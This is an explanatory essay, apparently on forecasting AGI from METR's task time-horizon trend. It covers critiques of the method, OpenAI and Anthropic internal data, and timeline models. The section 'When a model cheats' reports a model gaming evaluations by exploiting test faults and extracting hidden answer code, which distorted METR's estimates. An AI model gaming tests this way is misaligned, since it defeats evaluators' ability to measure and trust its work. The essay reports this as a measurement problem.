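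Neither target is an agreed mark of AGI. The last column is relevant to a researcher who thinks AGI requires a system to run a year-long project, but no column covers common sense in a kitchen, which another researcher might require.

The choice of period has already led one careful forecaster to underestimate progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a prediction made when Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The author suspected that the recent pace was faster, raised the median guess to 24 hours, and gave an 80% chance that the horizon would be below about 40. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and reached about 12 hours. If Astra's work week means 40 hours, the outcome is at the very top of the author's range.

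Forecasters shouldn't always use the recent rate, because a short period contains few models and one unusual release can change the slope a great deal. The essay *METR Time Horizons* fitted both periods and found a recent doubling time of about 3.5 months. It also drew a third line, on which the doubling time returned to seven months by the end of 2026. The November results don't fit that line, but nobody could have ruled it out from the data available when the essay was written.

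### When a model cheats

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates. The model often exploited faults in the tests instead of doing the tasks. In one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness.

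| How METR scores the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each rule assumes something about what the model would have done if it couldn't cheat. Scoring the cheating attempts as failures assumes it would always have failed, and scoring them as successes assumes it would always have succeeded. Leaving them out isn't neutral either, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level.

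The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings. A forecaster who extends the trend from 270 hours rather than 11.3 will expect every later milestone about 16 months sooner if the doubling time is 3.6 months, or 32 months sooner if it is seven months.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. This judgement is reasonable, but because it relies partly on the trend, Sol can't also count as further evidence for the trend.

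### How long does a task take a person?

The human times are less certain than they appear on the chart. METR uses only successful attempts, so a task that most people fail can get a short time if the one person who succeeds is quick. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the LessWrong author ErnestScribbler, reruns the analysis with different treatments of this problem. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's professionals were systematically fast or slow by about as much as individuals differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

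The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. We would expect this, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler gives the example of METR recruiting stronger people for the harder tasks, but could not test for this without data that METR hasn't released.

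Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem when they dropped the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Without that assumption, the model predicted success on held-out data better. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

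Between GPT-4 and o1, the horizon grew from about 4 minutes to 40. Much of that growth therefore took place at lengths where extra minutes added little difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But if doublings at some lengths can require little added ability, forecasters who use the trend to measure ability can't assume that a doubling from one month to two will be as easy or as hard as earlier doublings.

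### Fifty percent of tidy tasks

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objected to the panic that followed METR's figure for Mythos. He called the 50% threshold arbitrary and argued that the chart does not address reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. The imaginary model above shows how much reliability can matter, since its four-hour horizon shrinks to about a minute for someone who needs it to be right 99% of the time.

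METR replies to this kind of objection that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It also notes that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects the same at higher levels, though it has not measured the growth of the 99% horizon. If METR is right, accepting Marcus's objection greatly reduces the length of work we can entrust to a model today but has less effect on how fast that length is growing. A hundredfold gap takes between six and seven doublings to close, or about two years at the November rate.

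The choice of tasks is a more serious problem. In *Against the METR graph*, the researcher and critic Nathan Witkin lists ways the tasks differ from real work, all of which METR had acknowledged. A program can score every answer. No task requires working with or against other agents, few involve a scarce resource, and few carry a penalty for a single mistake. He concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace office workers.

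The exponential growth extends beyond programming. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar growth in other areas, including self-driving and computer use, though the starting points were very different and the data were often weaker. But METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a forecaster can't take the date for one kind of work directly from the trend for another.

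METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, which METR's researchers graded and found no use for. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays these results from a report in MIT Technology Review. They show that models lag on such work, but they are the first measurements, and a trend needs several over time.

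### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI

Real work inside AI companies offers a check on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November, gives the estimated share of research tasks that its agents completed on their own:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

At a success rate of about 50%, OpenAI's agents could therefore handle tasks of roughly two to four hours in October, while METR's result for Astra was about a work week. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

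Naam draws a much harsher conclusion from the same company's data. He estimates that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time is about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Estimates based on the benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict, so the gap is widening.

Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the task. Naam reports estimates that an expert who knows the area could be up to ten times as fast, which would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

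His claim about growth depends on the 80% threshold. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks (35%) than they had in March on tasks half as long (23%). If success keeps falling with length at the rate the table shows, the task length at which agents succeed 23% of the time doubled about twice in those seven months, or once every three to four months, which is close to METR's rate.

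Both readings can be correct. Agents may be getting much better at long tasks while still failing one short task in five because of vague instructions or broken tools. Naam tried to correct for such failures, but deciding how many of them the model caused takes judgement. The mix of tasks may also have changed, since researchers tend to hand over harder work as agents improve. Naam's figure is more useful for forecasting when AI will need no supervision, while the table is more useful for estimating how quickly AI is taking on longer work.

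### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In August, the company said it was still below this pace. It invited METR to check that statement, and METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data.

METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Its best guess for the overall pace of progress was also about double, with a range from 1.3 to 3. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR credited about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. (RSI is recursive self-improvement,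 in which AI systems develop better AI systems.)

People who accepted these scores still disagreed about what they showed. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold already. Mowshowitz, who quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised only that others were surprised. He also points out that the interpretation depends heavily on which models are charted. With only public models, a reader can see one jump at Mythos and an otherwise steady pace. Including Anthropic's unreleased models strengthens the case for a lasting acceleration.

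Even with those models, more than one pattern fits the data. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew the chart several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also matched the scores quite well. The two patterns lead to different forecasts because a jump raises the level once, while a steeper slope keeps adding to it every year.

The old and new trend lines on METR's chart give very different forecasts of task length. The index rises by about 15 points a year on the old line and about 29 on the new one. If five points equal one doubling, time horizons would double about every four months on the old line and every two months on the new one. A fivefold or tenfold increase in task length would then take about half as long on the new line, although nobody has checked that the five-point rule still holds for the unreleased models.

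The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. Naam says that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Both could be right, because spending also pays for staff and experiments. The cause matters for the forecast because gains from catching up end once a company has caught up, and spending can't grow faster than income forever. If AI itself caused most of the acceleration, better models could keep it going.

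Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR acknowledges that readers must rely on its judgement more than they ideally would. For outsiders, the most important number in the report is therefore closer to an expert's impression than to a measurement, even if METR's investigators had excellent data.

### From a task length to a date

Forecasting AGI from a trend requires specifying what the trend must reach and what happens along the way. The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, makes the most prominent attempt. It considers time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue together, and its target is an AI that can do all the work of AI research.

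The trend in horizons has a large effect on its answer. In the version of its model available in spring 2026, with the other settings left alone, a doubling time of two months put such an AI in July 2027, and a doubling time of one month put it in January 2027. The measurements can narrow down this setting, but other parts of the forecast depend more on judgement:

- **Benchmark time and real time.** The authors of AI 2027 recognised that a task in METR's set may be easier than real work of the same length. Naam's comparison suggests that the gap is large, at least at 80% success.
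- **The length that is long enough.** No measurement shows whether an AI could replace a research team once it can finish tasks of a month, a year or ten years.
- **The effect on research.** Coding uplift comes largely from people's estimates of their own productivity, and those estimates have been wrong before.
- **The meaning of revenue.** Accountants can measure it well, but customers may pay for a product that is cheap and convenient without its being close to human ability.

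The project published new timelines after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees that shorter timelines make sense but disagrees about how much shorter they should be. Contrary to the project's view, he puts the chance of an AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 a little below 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting, and thinks many of them should have changed their minds months earlier, based on evidence that was already public.

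RAND's review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, finds real predictive value in the growth of computing power and in scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and its size, data and computing power. But it warns that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years, and that the field has no AGI forecasts with known outcomes to test its methods against. It recommends that independent groups look for failures in influential forecasting models, as happens in climate science, and that forecasters compare several imperfect signals instead of trusting one.

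Others can check METR's chart because METR published most of its data and code. This allowed Nguyen and Fithian to show where a doubling means less than it seems to, and ErnestScribbler to show that the doubling time holds under most changes to the human times. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its statistical method that had affected its results. Nobody can test Greg Brockman's feeling that the AGI era has begun, or Yann LeCun's that it is a long way off, in this way, by changing one assumption and redoing the analysis. The same applies to the judgement that a certain task length would amount to AGI, so a forecaster who relies on the chart should state that length and her reasons for choosing it.
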